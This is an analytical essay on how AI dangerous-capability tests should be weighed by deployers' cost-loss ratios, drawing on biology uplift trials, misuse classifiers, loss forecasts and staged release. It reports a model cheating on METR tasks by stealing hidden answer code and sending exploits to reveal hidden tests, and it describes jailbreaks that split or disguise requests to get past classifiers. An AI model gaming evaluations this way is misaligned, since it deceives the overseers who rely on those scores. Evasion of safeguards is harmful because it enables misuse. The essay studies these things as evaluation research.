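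If "capability present" means that a model makes a novice substantially more likely to finish laboratory work of this kind, a flag based on the written tests looks like a false alarm. The trial doesn't prove this, because it could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group to complete the sequence, but far fewer did. This left the trial with only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

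Suppose someone had thought beforehand that the models either double the odds or do nothing, and had considered the two equally likely. Learning that the trial found no significant difference should lower the probability of doubling from 50 per cent to about 40. Someone who had been choosing between tripling and no effect should go down to about 22 per cent. (The counts themselves, 4 against 5, are somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect than the words "not significant".)

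Other details also suggest that the language models helped somewhat. Participants with models got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In cell culture, 69 per cent of them succeeded, against 55 per cent of those without. This difference just missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Participants with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. With a few more weeks, some of this progress might have led to finished work.

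The novices may not have used the models as well as they could have, either. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask about a dish of cells. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone wouldn't have changed the result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case for frontier models, and better models have appeared since.

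The trial also removed some of the obstacles a real attacker would face, by giving participants an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials and by simplifying some of the tasks. This makes a false alarm more plausible, because help that fails in an equipped laboratory would presumably fail in a garage. People disagree, though, about how much protection practical difficulty provides. A commenter on the LessWrong post *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, who learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern, calls the need for hands-on skill a very thin line of defence. Hong and colleagues' results support both sides. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor, but hardly anyone in either group completed the whole sequence.

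Even if every flag on these models was wrong, we couldn't estimate F from the trial. Estimating F requires results for many separate harmless models, but participants could switch freely between several related ones, so the results cover only one generation of models as a group. The participants were also novices, so a flag that means "gives useful help to a trained biologist" could be correct for the same models.

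Evidence from newer models is thin. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial comparing how much an early version of its Beam model and another company's model, Kimi K3, helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a virus. Graders checked the plans against 14 things that a workable plan should contain, but nobody carried out the plans in a laboratory. Reflection writes that, because of the small sample and one significant outlier, it can conclude only that neither model offers material help to novices. But those limitations are a reason to conclude less than that. By Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's standard, Reflection would have to say how much help would count as material and show that the trial could have detected it. Reflection says it has started laboratory trials for more capable models. Until someone publishes a laboratory trial of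 2026 models, the results of Hong and colleagues, which cover models more than a year old, remain the main evidence on whether strong biology scores are false alarms.

Cyber tests can raise false alarms for a similar reason. AISI's two older ranges had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off security alerts, so AISI said it couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The model's success on The Last Ones was a hit for a deployer worried about attacks on weakly defended companies, but it could have been a false alarm for one who counts a model as dangerous only if it can break into hardened networks.

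### When the verdict depends on how cheating counts

Two evaluators can watch the same model do the same tasks and score it differently. METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon on a set of software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and on another it included exploits in its submissions designed to reveal the hidden tests.

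| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out of the data | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As a success | more than 270 | not given |

Suppose a developer had set its pass mark at 40 hours, about a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's standard method and been flagged under either of the others. The choice of method therefore affects the test's error rates. Counting cheating as failure risks missing a model that cheated but could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success risks flagging a model that can't do the work at all. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a stricter sentence in the instructions might change the score.

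METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so it relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. In the cost-loss model, that judgement counts as a pass, so a deployer needs to know the error rates of METR's experts, who have made few such judgements and can seldom check whether they were right.

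Whether to count a stolen answer as a success depends on the capability being tested. Stealing the answer to a task is little evidence that a model could carry out long research projects on its own. But getting at files the testers had tried to hide is a small example of hacking, so it would be a mistake to score it as a failure when testing for that.

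## What protection and loss cost different deployers

Even if a deployer knows a test's exact error rates, it can't decide whether to follow the test without some idea of its own cost-loss ratio. Developers have measured parts of the cost of protection (C) for a few kinds of protection. There are only forecasts of the loss (L), and in one of the most detailed, the high estimate is a hundred times the low one.

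### Four deployers

| Deployer | What makes up C | What makes up L | Where α tends to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Computing, wrongly refused requests, engineers, delayed sales | Misuse by customers until the developer notices and reacts | Low for automatic filters, possibly high for a delay |
| Publisher of open weights | Users, reputation and research lost by not publishing | Misuse by anyone who keeps a copy | Unclear, because both C and L are large |
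| Company using a bought model | Access controls, or the work the model would have done | Break-ins and damage to its own systems | Low for access controls, high for doing without the model |
| Public body | Later or worse services | Harm to anyone it is responsible for | Low |

A deployer has a separate ratio for each kind of protection it could buy. For example, a company might want to give an AI agent access to its internal systems. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites an average cost of $4.88 million for a data breach in 2024. If an agent able to hack, given broad access, would add ten percentage points to the company's yearly chance of such a breach, L is $488,000. Access controls at $40,000 a year would give α = 0.08, inside the running case's range of 0.027 to 0.308. Keeping the agent out, at a cost of $300,000 in lost productivity, would give 0.61, above that range,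 so no flag from that test could justify it. Only the breach cost is a real figure, and it is an average over breaches of all kinds. Many companies seem not to have bought even the cheaper protection. In a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey, also cited by Choi, 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed.

A better model can raise both C and L for such a company. In Choi's theory, a company chooses how widely to deploy a model, x, and how much to spend on security, d. If k is the model's capability, the expected loss from a breach is

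$$\frac{x}{x+d}\cdot\lambda x k.$$

The fraction is the probability of a breach, and λ reflects how much damage a breach does in that company. Capability increases the damage only because companies tend to give more capable models wider access. Against this loss Choi sets a productivity gain of (k + μ)x − x²/2, where μ stands for how well the company has organised itself to use AI. If the company chooses d to minimise its total security costs, and λk is above 1, its best level of deployment is

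$$x = k+\mu+1-2\sqrt{\lambda k}.$$

With λ = 4 and μ = 5, deployment falls from 3 to 2 as capability rises from 1 to 4, and returns to 3 only when capability reaches 9. Choi calls this a deployment paradox. The paradox disappears if the company can use a more capable model without giving it more access.

A publisher of open weights has fewer protections to choose from. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* explains that a safeguard in an open model has to withstand someone who can change any part of the model. If no safeguard can, the only reliable protection is not to publish, and C is everything the publisher hoped to gain by publishing. L includes harm for as long as people keep using the copies. However, once someone else publishes an equally capable model, the first one adds little further harm, so a publisher only a few months ahead of its rivals has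 a much smaller L than one years ahead.

A public body's cost-loss ratio should be low when its decision affects the general public, because it has reason to count harm to everyone. But a ministry buying an AI office assistant for its own staff is in much the same position as a company.

### What misuse classifiers cost

The most precise figures for C come from misuse classifiers, programs that monitor conversations with an AI model and block requests for help with, for example, a chemical weapon. Anthropic's first paper on its classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), estimates that they added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but this figure is imprecise because it represents only about 19 conversations.

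*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs much less compute. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads signals the model has already computed, checks every exchange with almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier, made from a small language model, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic tried this on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The table compares the system with earlier designs. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

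| System | Computing, relative to the older design | Queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent of the 2025 paper. The table gives a fairer comparison, in which refusals fell only from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent and two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The large improvement is in computing cost. If the older design added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds about 0.8 per cent. A developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models would then pay about $83 million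 for classifiers instead of $2.4 billion.

Refusals could cost as much as the computing. At a billion queries a day, a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent stops about 180 million queries a year. If each refusal costs 50 cents in wasted time or lost business, the total is about $91 million. A biotechnology company using the model may lose much more than an average customer, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

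The cost of a delay is harder to estimate. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a game-theoretic study of when to release AI models, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) write that they could not base this cost on public data, so they tried a range of values. The sales a model would have made during the delay overstate the cost if customers keep paying for the previous model in the meantime, and understate it if customers leave for a competitor and stay there.

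### Estimates of the loss

Most published estimates of L concern biology. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which OpenAI's o3 did in April 2025, and to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus.

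The 1.25 per cent forecast is the right one for L because both are conditional on the capability really being there. The 1.5 per cent forecast is conditional only on a test result, so it presumably already allows for the chance that the test overstates what a model can do. Using it for L would count that chance twice.

AI with the capability therefore adds 0.95 percentage points of risk a year, or at least 950 expected deaths. If each life is valued at $8.75 million, the figure the US emergency agency FEMA uses, the added loss is at least $8 billion a year. An epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people, though. If it killed 2.5 million, the added loss would be about $210 billion a year.

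The figure of 2.5 million comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which estimates the loss from attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti starts with the number of people who have the necessary resources, then estimates the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths. AI has the dangerous capability if, in a laboratory trial, it enables an additional 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if it also helps plan an attack.

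| | Without the capability | With it, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The increase of 12,000 deaths a year is valued at about $100 billion, with a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. Among the six experts alone, the median rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase valued at about $18 billion. They had all first read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, which may have moved their estimates closer to Righetti's.

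These loss estimates are based on a demanding definition of the capability. The models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed no sign of meeting it, so flagging them would not have indicated a danger of this size. A developer that flags models at a lower level of capability has to use a smaller L. The estimates also cover losses to society as a whole from AI in general, and a single developer is responsible for only part of those losses.

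### When no ratio can be defended

Suppose the classifiers of the developer with the $10 billion running bill would prevent half of the loss. The relevant ratio is the cost of the classifiers divided by the loss they prevent. Counting only computing costs, the ratio is as follows.

| Loss per year | 2025 classifiers ($2.4 billion) | New classifiers ($83 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.47 | 0.017 |
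| $100 billion | 0.047 | 0.0017 |
| $1 trillion | 0.0047 | 0.00017 |

For the 2025 classifiers, the ratio could be above, inside or below the range where the test in the running case is useful, depending on L. The new classifiers are so cheap that the ratio is below that range for all three values of L. A developer that accepted any of these losses as its own would therefore run the new classifiers whatever the test result. The test would be useful to a developer only if its L were between about $0.5 billion and $6 billion, which is possible if it counts only the losses that fall on itself.

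If holding the model back costs $10 billion and prevents the whole loss, α could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1, so the deployer can't tell whether it should always protect, follow the test or never protect. The highest estimate of L is 100 times the lowest, but the highest cost-loss ratio in the running range is only about 11 times the lowest. A deployer that takes the whole interval of estimates seriously therefore can't be sure that its ratio is inside the range, though it may be sure that its ratio is outside, as with the new classifiers.

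Average expense is proportional to L, so a deployer that only wants to minimise the average could use the mean of its estimates of L. Righetti's central figures are medians, and the mean is much higher because the estimates extend much further above the median than below it. If they are roughly lognormal, the mean loss is about four times the median, or some $400 billion a year. This mean depends mainly on the very high estimates, for which there is the least evidence. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later Forecasting Research Institute survey on similar risks, also found a wide range of opinion.

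### Costs that grow with use

Some costs of protection are the same however many people use the model. A developer has to build and test its classifiers once, but it pays for computing and loses business through refusals on every query. Suppose C = 2 + N, where N is the number of users in millions. If L stays at 100, the deployer gains from the running test when

$$0.027 < \frac{2+N}{100} < 0.308,$$

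which means between about 0.7 and 29 million users. A smaller deployer should always protect and a larger one never should.

With L fixed, a deployer with 50 million users should ignore a flag, while one with half a million should protect even after a pass. This seems perverse, and it happens because a fixed L implies that more users bring no more danger. That may be about right if the main threat is one determined group that would get access to the model anyway. For opportunistic misuse, L should grow with N.

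| Users N (millions) | C | α if L = 100 | α if L = 10N | α if L = 100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.070 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 22 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 52 | 0.52 | 0.104 | 0.0104 |

When L is proportional to N, α falls towards the cost of protection per user divided by the loss per user, because the fixed cost of 2 matters less as N grows. With L = 10N, α falls towards 0.1, so the deployer enters the range at just under a million users and stays in it. With L = 100N, α falls towards 0.01, and above about 1.2 million users the deployer should always protect. If L also has a fixed part, α moves steadily from the ratio of the fixed parts to the ratio of the per-user parts, which can be a rise or a fall.

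L may also grow faster than use. In Choi's formula, if a company doubles its deployment from 1 to 2 and leaves security spending at 3, its expected loss more than triples, because a breach becomes both more likely and more damaging. If the company also doubles its security spending, its expected loss doubles. A publisher of open weights doesn't know N, because it can't count the people who run copies on their own machines.

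### Protection that prevents only part of the loss

So far we have usually assumed that protection, at cost C, prevents the whole loss. Richardson also gives a general version of the model in which each of the four combinations of action and outcome has its own expense. If protection prevents only a share e of the loss, the expenses are as follows.

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
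| Deployer protects | C + (1 − e)L | C |
| Deployer does not protect | L | 0 |

In Richardson's general formula, the deployer divides what it wastes by protecting against a harmless model by the sum of that waste and the net saving from protecting against a dangerous one. The waste is C and the net saving is eL − C, so the ratio becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{C}{eL}.$$

All the results for H, F and s still hold when this α replaces the old one. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, show that the rest of the loss cancels out of V because it occurs whenever the event occurs, whatever the user does, and so adds the same amount to the expense of every policy.

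With C = 20 and e = 0.5 in the running case, α rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the deployer no longer gains from following the test. Following it costs 11.2 per model (5.2 for protection, 2 from misses and 4 from losses that protection failed to prevent), while never protecting costs 10. Less effective protection can also make the test useful to a deployer that would otherwise ignore it. A deployer with C = 1 always protects when protection is complete, but if protection prevents only 30 per cent of the loss, its ratio rises to 0.033 and it gains slightly by not protecting models that pass. Deployers with L = 100 gain from the test when C is between 2.7e and 30.8e, so this range moves down and narrows as protection gets worse.

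It is hard to estimate e. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that a package of measures would reduce the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, removing about 90 per cent of the risk AI had added. The package included safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), a ban on open weights for frontier models, and laws requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. No developer can implement the whole package, and one that publishes its model's weights rules out part of it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) says that people working on AI security have no systematic way to turn tests of safeguards into estimates of risk, and sets out one possible method for models served through a developer's interface.

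Attack tests of Anthropic's classifiers show the difficulty. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the newest system in about 198,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the newest system were as weak as the older one and attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding at most one. A low rate per attempt also doesn't translate directly into e, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and can then share the method. The one successful attack on the newest system took 30 hours.

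But an attack that gets past a classifier doesn't necessarily restore the full danger, because disguising a request can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of splitting up and disguising a request to get past the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one method and 49 per cent with the other. Better disguises may reduce performance less.

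Developers usually combine several layers of safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each layer has its own ratio of cost to loss prevented, and later layers are harder to justify. Suppose two independent layers cost 10 each and each stops half of whatever reaches it. The first prevents a loss of 50, so its ratio is 0.2. The second prevents half of the remaining 50, or 25, so its ratio is 0.4. After a flag in the running case, the deployer should buy the first layer but not the second.

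Richardson's general table also lets the protection cost depend on whether the model has the capability. Skill at finding software flaws is useful to defenders, so withholding a model that has it sacrifices more benefit than withholding one that lacks it. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. If complete protection costs 10 for a harmless model and 30 for a dangerous one, the deployer wastes 10 on a false alarm and saves 70 on a hit. Its ratio is 10/80 = 0.125 instead of 0.1.

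In the same table, a publisher loses more from a miss because it cannot recall its weights. Suppose an unprotected dangerous model causes a loss of 100 a year and protection costs 5 a year. A developer that serves the model itself and would discover a miss after three months loses 25, then pays 3.75 for protection over the rest of the year, so its cost-loss ratio α is 5/28.75 = 0.17. A publisher would lose the whole 100, so its α would be 0.05. Being unable to recall weights therefore lowers α and makes protection more attractive, while the much higher cost of not publishing raises α.

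### Early access for defenders

A developer can also give a model to defenders first and to everyone else later. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and Landolt and colleagues work out when a staged release makes sense. In their game, a developer chooses how many weeks to wait between the two releases. Defenders have to find a flaw in software, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then install it gradually. Attackers have to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work out the flaw from a patch defenders have already shipped. Each week, each side can attempt one step, and its success rate depends on which AI model it has.

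Attackers have fewer steps to complete, so giving both sides the same better model does little for defenders. Moving both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defenders' losses nearly unchanged. Giving defenders early access gives them an advantage, because for a while they have the new model and attackers have only the previous one. Withholding the new model from both sides doesn't.

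For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best delay is 24 weeks if there are two flaws and 12 weeks if there is only one. The 24-week delay reduces defenders' losses by 3.48, where 1 is the loss from one week of attacks through a completely unpatched flaw. The developer loses 0.05 for each week of delay, or 1.2 in all, so the net gain over immediate release is 2.28.

The exact length of the delay is not very reliable. Landolt and colleagues chose the cost of 0.05 from a range in which neither immediate release nor a permanent embargo is best, and a higher cost shortens the delay. The success rates came from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1. Early access remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations that varied those rates, but they kept the same model of how attack and defence work.

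In the cost-loss model, staged release is a third action with its own cost. Let the loss L be 100, as before, and suppose that holding the model back costs 30 and prevents the whole loss, while staged release costs 5 and prevents 60 per cent of it. If q is the probability of danger, the average cost is 100q for immediate release, 5 + 40q for staged release and 30 for holding back. The deployer should release immediately if q is below 0.083, stage the release if q is between 0.083 and 0.625, and hold the model back if q is higher.

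| What the deployer knows | Probability of danger | Immediate release | Staged release | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test result | 0.10 | 10 | 9 | 30 |
| Pass | 0.027 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 30 |
| Flag | 0.308 | 30.8 | 17.3 | 30 |

With only two actions, this deployer had a ratio of 0.3 and saved just 0.2 per model by following the test. Now it can release after a pass and stage the release after a flag, which costs 6.5 on average. Without the test, its best policy is to stage every release, which costs 9, so the test saves 2.5 per model.

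A third action can also make the test worthless. If staged release cost 1 and removed 90 per cent of the loss, it would be the best choice for any probability above 0.011. The deployer would then stage every release, even when the model passes the test. Clayton's score can't distinguish these two cases, because it measures a range of single cost-loss ratios, while a deployer with three actions may have two thresholds.

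How much loss staged release prevents depends on what defenders can do with the extra time. Software companies can patch flaws in weeks or months. A few months' head start would probably help much less against a new virus, since people would have to develop, make and distribute vaccines or other defences. A developer whose model is flagged for both cyber and biological dangers might therefore stage the release to reduce the cyber risk and still need classifiers for the biological risk.

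## Where to set the pass mark

The rates in the running case (H = 0.8, F = 0.2) apply to only one pass mark. If the evaluators lower the mark, the test flags more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones, and raising it has the opposite effect. Moving the mark changes which deployers gain, even though the test gets no better at telling the two kinds of model apart.

### Trading misses for false alarms

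*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade-off with eye pressure, a sign of glaucoma. In the example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma have pressures from 10 to 50. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss some diseased eyes and wrongly diagnose some healthy ones. No mark avoids both errors, because the two groups overlap.

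Plotting H against F for every possible pass mark gives the error trade-off curve, which statisticians call the ROC (receiver operating characteristic). The curve runs from H = F = 0, where the test flags nothing, to H = F = 1, where it flags everything. The better the test, the closer the curve comes to the corner where H = 1 and F = 0.

Suppose the running case's test has three possible marks, at a base rate of 0.1.

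| Pass mark | H | F | Range of cost-loss ratios | Clayton score | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (a low score is enough for a flag) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.018 to 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Middle (the running case) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.027 to 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Strict (only a high score gets a flag) | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.045 to 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The strict mark's Clayton score is nearly three times the cautious mark's. But with L = 100, following the cautious mark costs 0.45C + 1 per model and following the strict one costs 0.105C + 4, so the cautious mark is cheaper for every deployer with C below about 8.7, or α below about 0.087. A deployer with α below 0.018 should ignore both marks and always protect, but if bound to one, it would still lose less with the cautious mark than with the strict one. The savings per model for deployers free to ignore the test are as follows.

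| Protection cost C | Cautious mark | Middle mark | Strict mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.7 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

In the earlier population of 100 deployers, half can protect at a cost of 1. The strict mark helps 50 deployers and saves 87 in total, the middle mark helps 45 and saves 119, and the cautious mark helps 40 and saves 98. An evaluator who chose the mark by its Clayton score would pick the strict one, which has the lowest total savings even though it helps the most deployers.

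Evaluators who want fewer flags should raise the mark rather than drop flags at random, the method Stephenson applied to Finley's tornado warnings. If they started from the cautious mark and dropped flags at random until F fell to 0.05, H would fall to 0.11. The strict mark has the same F but an H of 0.6, because raising the mark drops the flags with the weakest evidence first.

### The best mark for one deployer

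Lowering the mark a little raises H by dH and F by dF. For a deployer that follows the test, the extra hits save s(L − C)dH and the extra false alarms cost (1 − s)C dF. It pays to keep lowering the mark until the two are equal, which happens where

$$\frac{dH}{dF} = \frac{1-s}{s}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The left side is the slope of the trade-off curve. It is also a likelihood ratio, which compares how often dangerous and harmless models get a score exactly at the mark. Multiplying it by the base-rate odds gives the odds that a model with that score is dangerous, and the formula makes those odds equal to α/(1 − α). So the deployer should put the mark at the score where the probability of danger equals its own cost-loss ratio. (This assumes that a higher score always means a higher probability of danger.)

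A deployer with α = s does best at the point on the curve where the slope is 1, which is where H − F is largest. Medical statisticians call that difference the Youden index. *Decision curve analysis revisited* distinguishes this point from the point of greatest net benefit, which can lie elsewhere on the curve.

In a screening example from the National Academies, detecting a slow-growing cancer early adds half a year of life, and a false positive shortens life by 0.05 years. Because the loss from a false positive is a tenth of the gain from early detection, doctors should treat a result as positive once the probability of cancer exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

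Swets and colleagues compare two pass marks for breast cancer. Acting when the probability of cancer is at least 5 per cent finds 80 of 100 cancers and gives false alarms to 20 of 100 healthy women. Acting at 2 per cent finds 95 cancers and gives 50 false alarms. If one woman in 20 has cancer, the lower mark results in 38 more false alarms for each additional cancer found. Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless examination.

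With only three marks available, the slope rule becomes a comparison of score bands. These are the expected counts for 1,000 models.

| Score | Dangerous | Harmless | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the strict mark | 60 | 45 | 0.571 |
| From the middle mark to the strict one | 20 | 135 | 0.129 |
| From the cautious mark to the middle one | 10 | 180 | 0.053 |
| Below the cautious mark | 10 | 540 | 0.018 |

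A deployer should protect against every band whose probability of danger is above the deployer's α. It should use the cautious mark if α = 0.03, the middle mark if α = 0.1 and the strict mark if α = 0.3. If the base rate were 0.01, the four probabilities would fall to about 0.11, 0.013, 0.005 and 0.002, and the deployer with α = 0.03 should switch to the strict mark. Deployers who set their marks when dangerous models were rare should lower them if such models become common.

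### Publishing the score

If the evaluators publish the band instead of only a flag or a pass, each deployer can choose its own mark. The range of deployers who benefit then runs from 0.018, the bottom of the cautious mark's range, to 0.57, the top of the strict mark's. The total saving for the 100 deployers rises to 130, which is only 9 per cent more than the 119 from the best single mark but about 50 per cent more than the saving from the strict mark. Publishing the band therefore helps most when the evaluators would otherwise have chosen a mark that suits few of the deployers with much to gain.

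Richardson found the same thing with probability forecasts of unusually warm air over Europe. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 got 40 per cent of the value of perfect forecasts by acting whenever the forecast probability was at least 10 per cent, but got no value by acting only when it was above 50 per cent. No single threshold had value for every user. Palmer and Richardson later compared the ensemble with the European centre's single high-resolution forecast for summer rain in 2014. The ensemble had more value at every cost-loss ratio, and the single forecast had none for users with very high or very low ratios.

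Some of that advantage comes from better information, since an ensemble combines many runs. Palmer and Richardson note that the single forecast becomes more valuable if forecasters attach a spread of probabilities based on its past errors, though the ensemble still does better in the medium range. In the earlier European data, the single forecast's point lay close to the ensemble's trade-off curve, so most of the ensemble's advantage there probably came from letting users choose the probability at which to act.

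A deployer also needs to know how a score relates to the probability of danger, since a 39 per cent success rate on hard hacking challenges does not mean a 39 per cent probability of danger. CAWCR points out that probability forecasts give their full value only if they are reliable, which may require correcting them against past outcomes. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* describes a method that skips the correction and finds each user's best threshold directly from the forecasting system's past performance. Both approaches need many past cases with known outcomes. An AI evaluator with 20 dangerous reference models would have to estimate H at every pass mark from the same 20 results, which probably support no more than three or four broad bands.

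### How much evidence a pass must carry

A deployer that would otherwise protect needs a pass strong enough to justify release. Kaur derives how strong from the cost of the two errors. Let K be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, which in the cost-loss model is (L − C)/C. The deployer should release if the odds of danger after the pass are no higher than 1/K. With prior odds O, that requires

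$$\frac{1-H}{1-F} \le \frac{1}{K\,O}.$$

For a regulator that considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, α is 1/101. If the regulator starts from even odds, a pass has to lower the odds that the model is dangerous from 1:1 to 1:100. Kaur calculates how many independent harmful requests a model would have to handle without giving a harmful answer, assuming an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as a dangerous one. The last column applies the same formula to the running base rate.

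| Harmful answers from a dangerous model | Clean requests needed, even prior odds | Clean requests needed, base rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 478 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,813 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 48,156 |

The largest suite Kaur reviewed, with 2,100 requests, is enough only for the first row. Each failure of a red-team campaign like the one Kaur imagines cuts the odds to a ninth, so three independent failures are enough. If the base rate is below about 0.01, the regulator needs no evidence, because release already has the lower expected loss.

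Kaur's rule gives the strength of a clean result but not the chance of getting one. In the first row, the acceptable model gives a harmful answer once in 200 requests, so it has only about a 1 per cent chance of answering all 915 requests harmlessly. A pass would justify release, but the test would flag about 99 per cent of acceptable models and so would almost never change what the regulator does.

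A longer test with a pass mark that allows some harmful answers works much better. Even 15 harmful answers in 3,000 requests cut the odds that the model is dangerous a hundredfold, because the dangerous model would give 30 on average. If up to 15 harmful answers count as a pass, the acceptable model passes about 57 per cent of the time and the dangerous one about 0.2 per cent of the time.

### Whether to favour avoiding misses

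An uplift study measures how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that such studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science and guard more against missing a dangerous model than against raising a false alarm, because a miss does more harm.

If a statistically significant uplift counts as a flag, the significance level is the false alarm rate (F) for a model that gives no help, and the study's power is the hit rate (H). Behavioural researchers often accept F = 0.05 and H = 0.8. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a power of at least 95 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. At that minimum power, both error rates are 5 per cent, so their standard doesn't favour avoiding misses over avoiding false alarms.

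A miss costs more than a false alarm for any deployer with α below 0.5, which probably covers most deployers. That alone doesn't justify accepting more false alarms to avoid misses, because harmless models may far outnumber dangerous ones, giving more chances for false alarms than for misses.

Suppose a study has H = 0.8 at F = 0.05. With the usual bell-curve approximation and a one-sided test, relaxing the significance level to 20 per cent would raise H to 0.95 and F to 0.20, an increase of 15 percentage points in each. With a base rate of 0.1 and C = 20, a miss adds four times as much avoidable expense as a false alarm, but there are nine harmless models for every dangerous one. Relaxing the level would therefore reduce the average expense per model from misses by 1.2 but increase that from false alarms by 2.7.

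Relaxing the level, like any equal change in the two rates, helps a deployer only if α is below the base rate. At a base rate of 0.01, Vaccaro and colleagues' priority on avoiding misses is right for deployers with ratios below 0.01, which could include a developer with very cheap classifiers. At a base rate of 0.5, it is right for everyone whose protection costs less than half the loss, so comparing the two costs is enough. A developer with α = 0.3 that is deciding whether to hold a model back should favour avoiding misses only if it thinks the model has more than a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous.

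Reaching 95 per cent power without relaxing the significance level takes about 75 per cent more participants. If the extra participants cost nothing, every deployer who already benefited gains more, and at a base rate of 0.1 the range of cost-loss ratios at which deployers benefit widens from 0.023–0.64 to 0.006–0.68.

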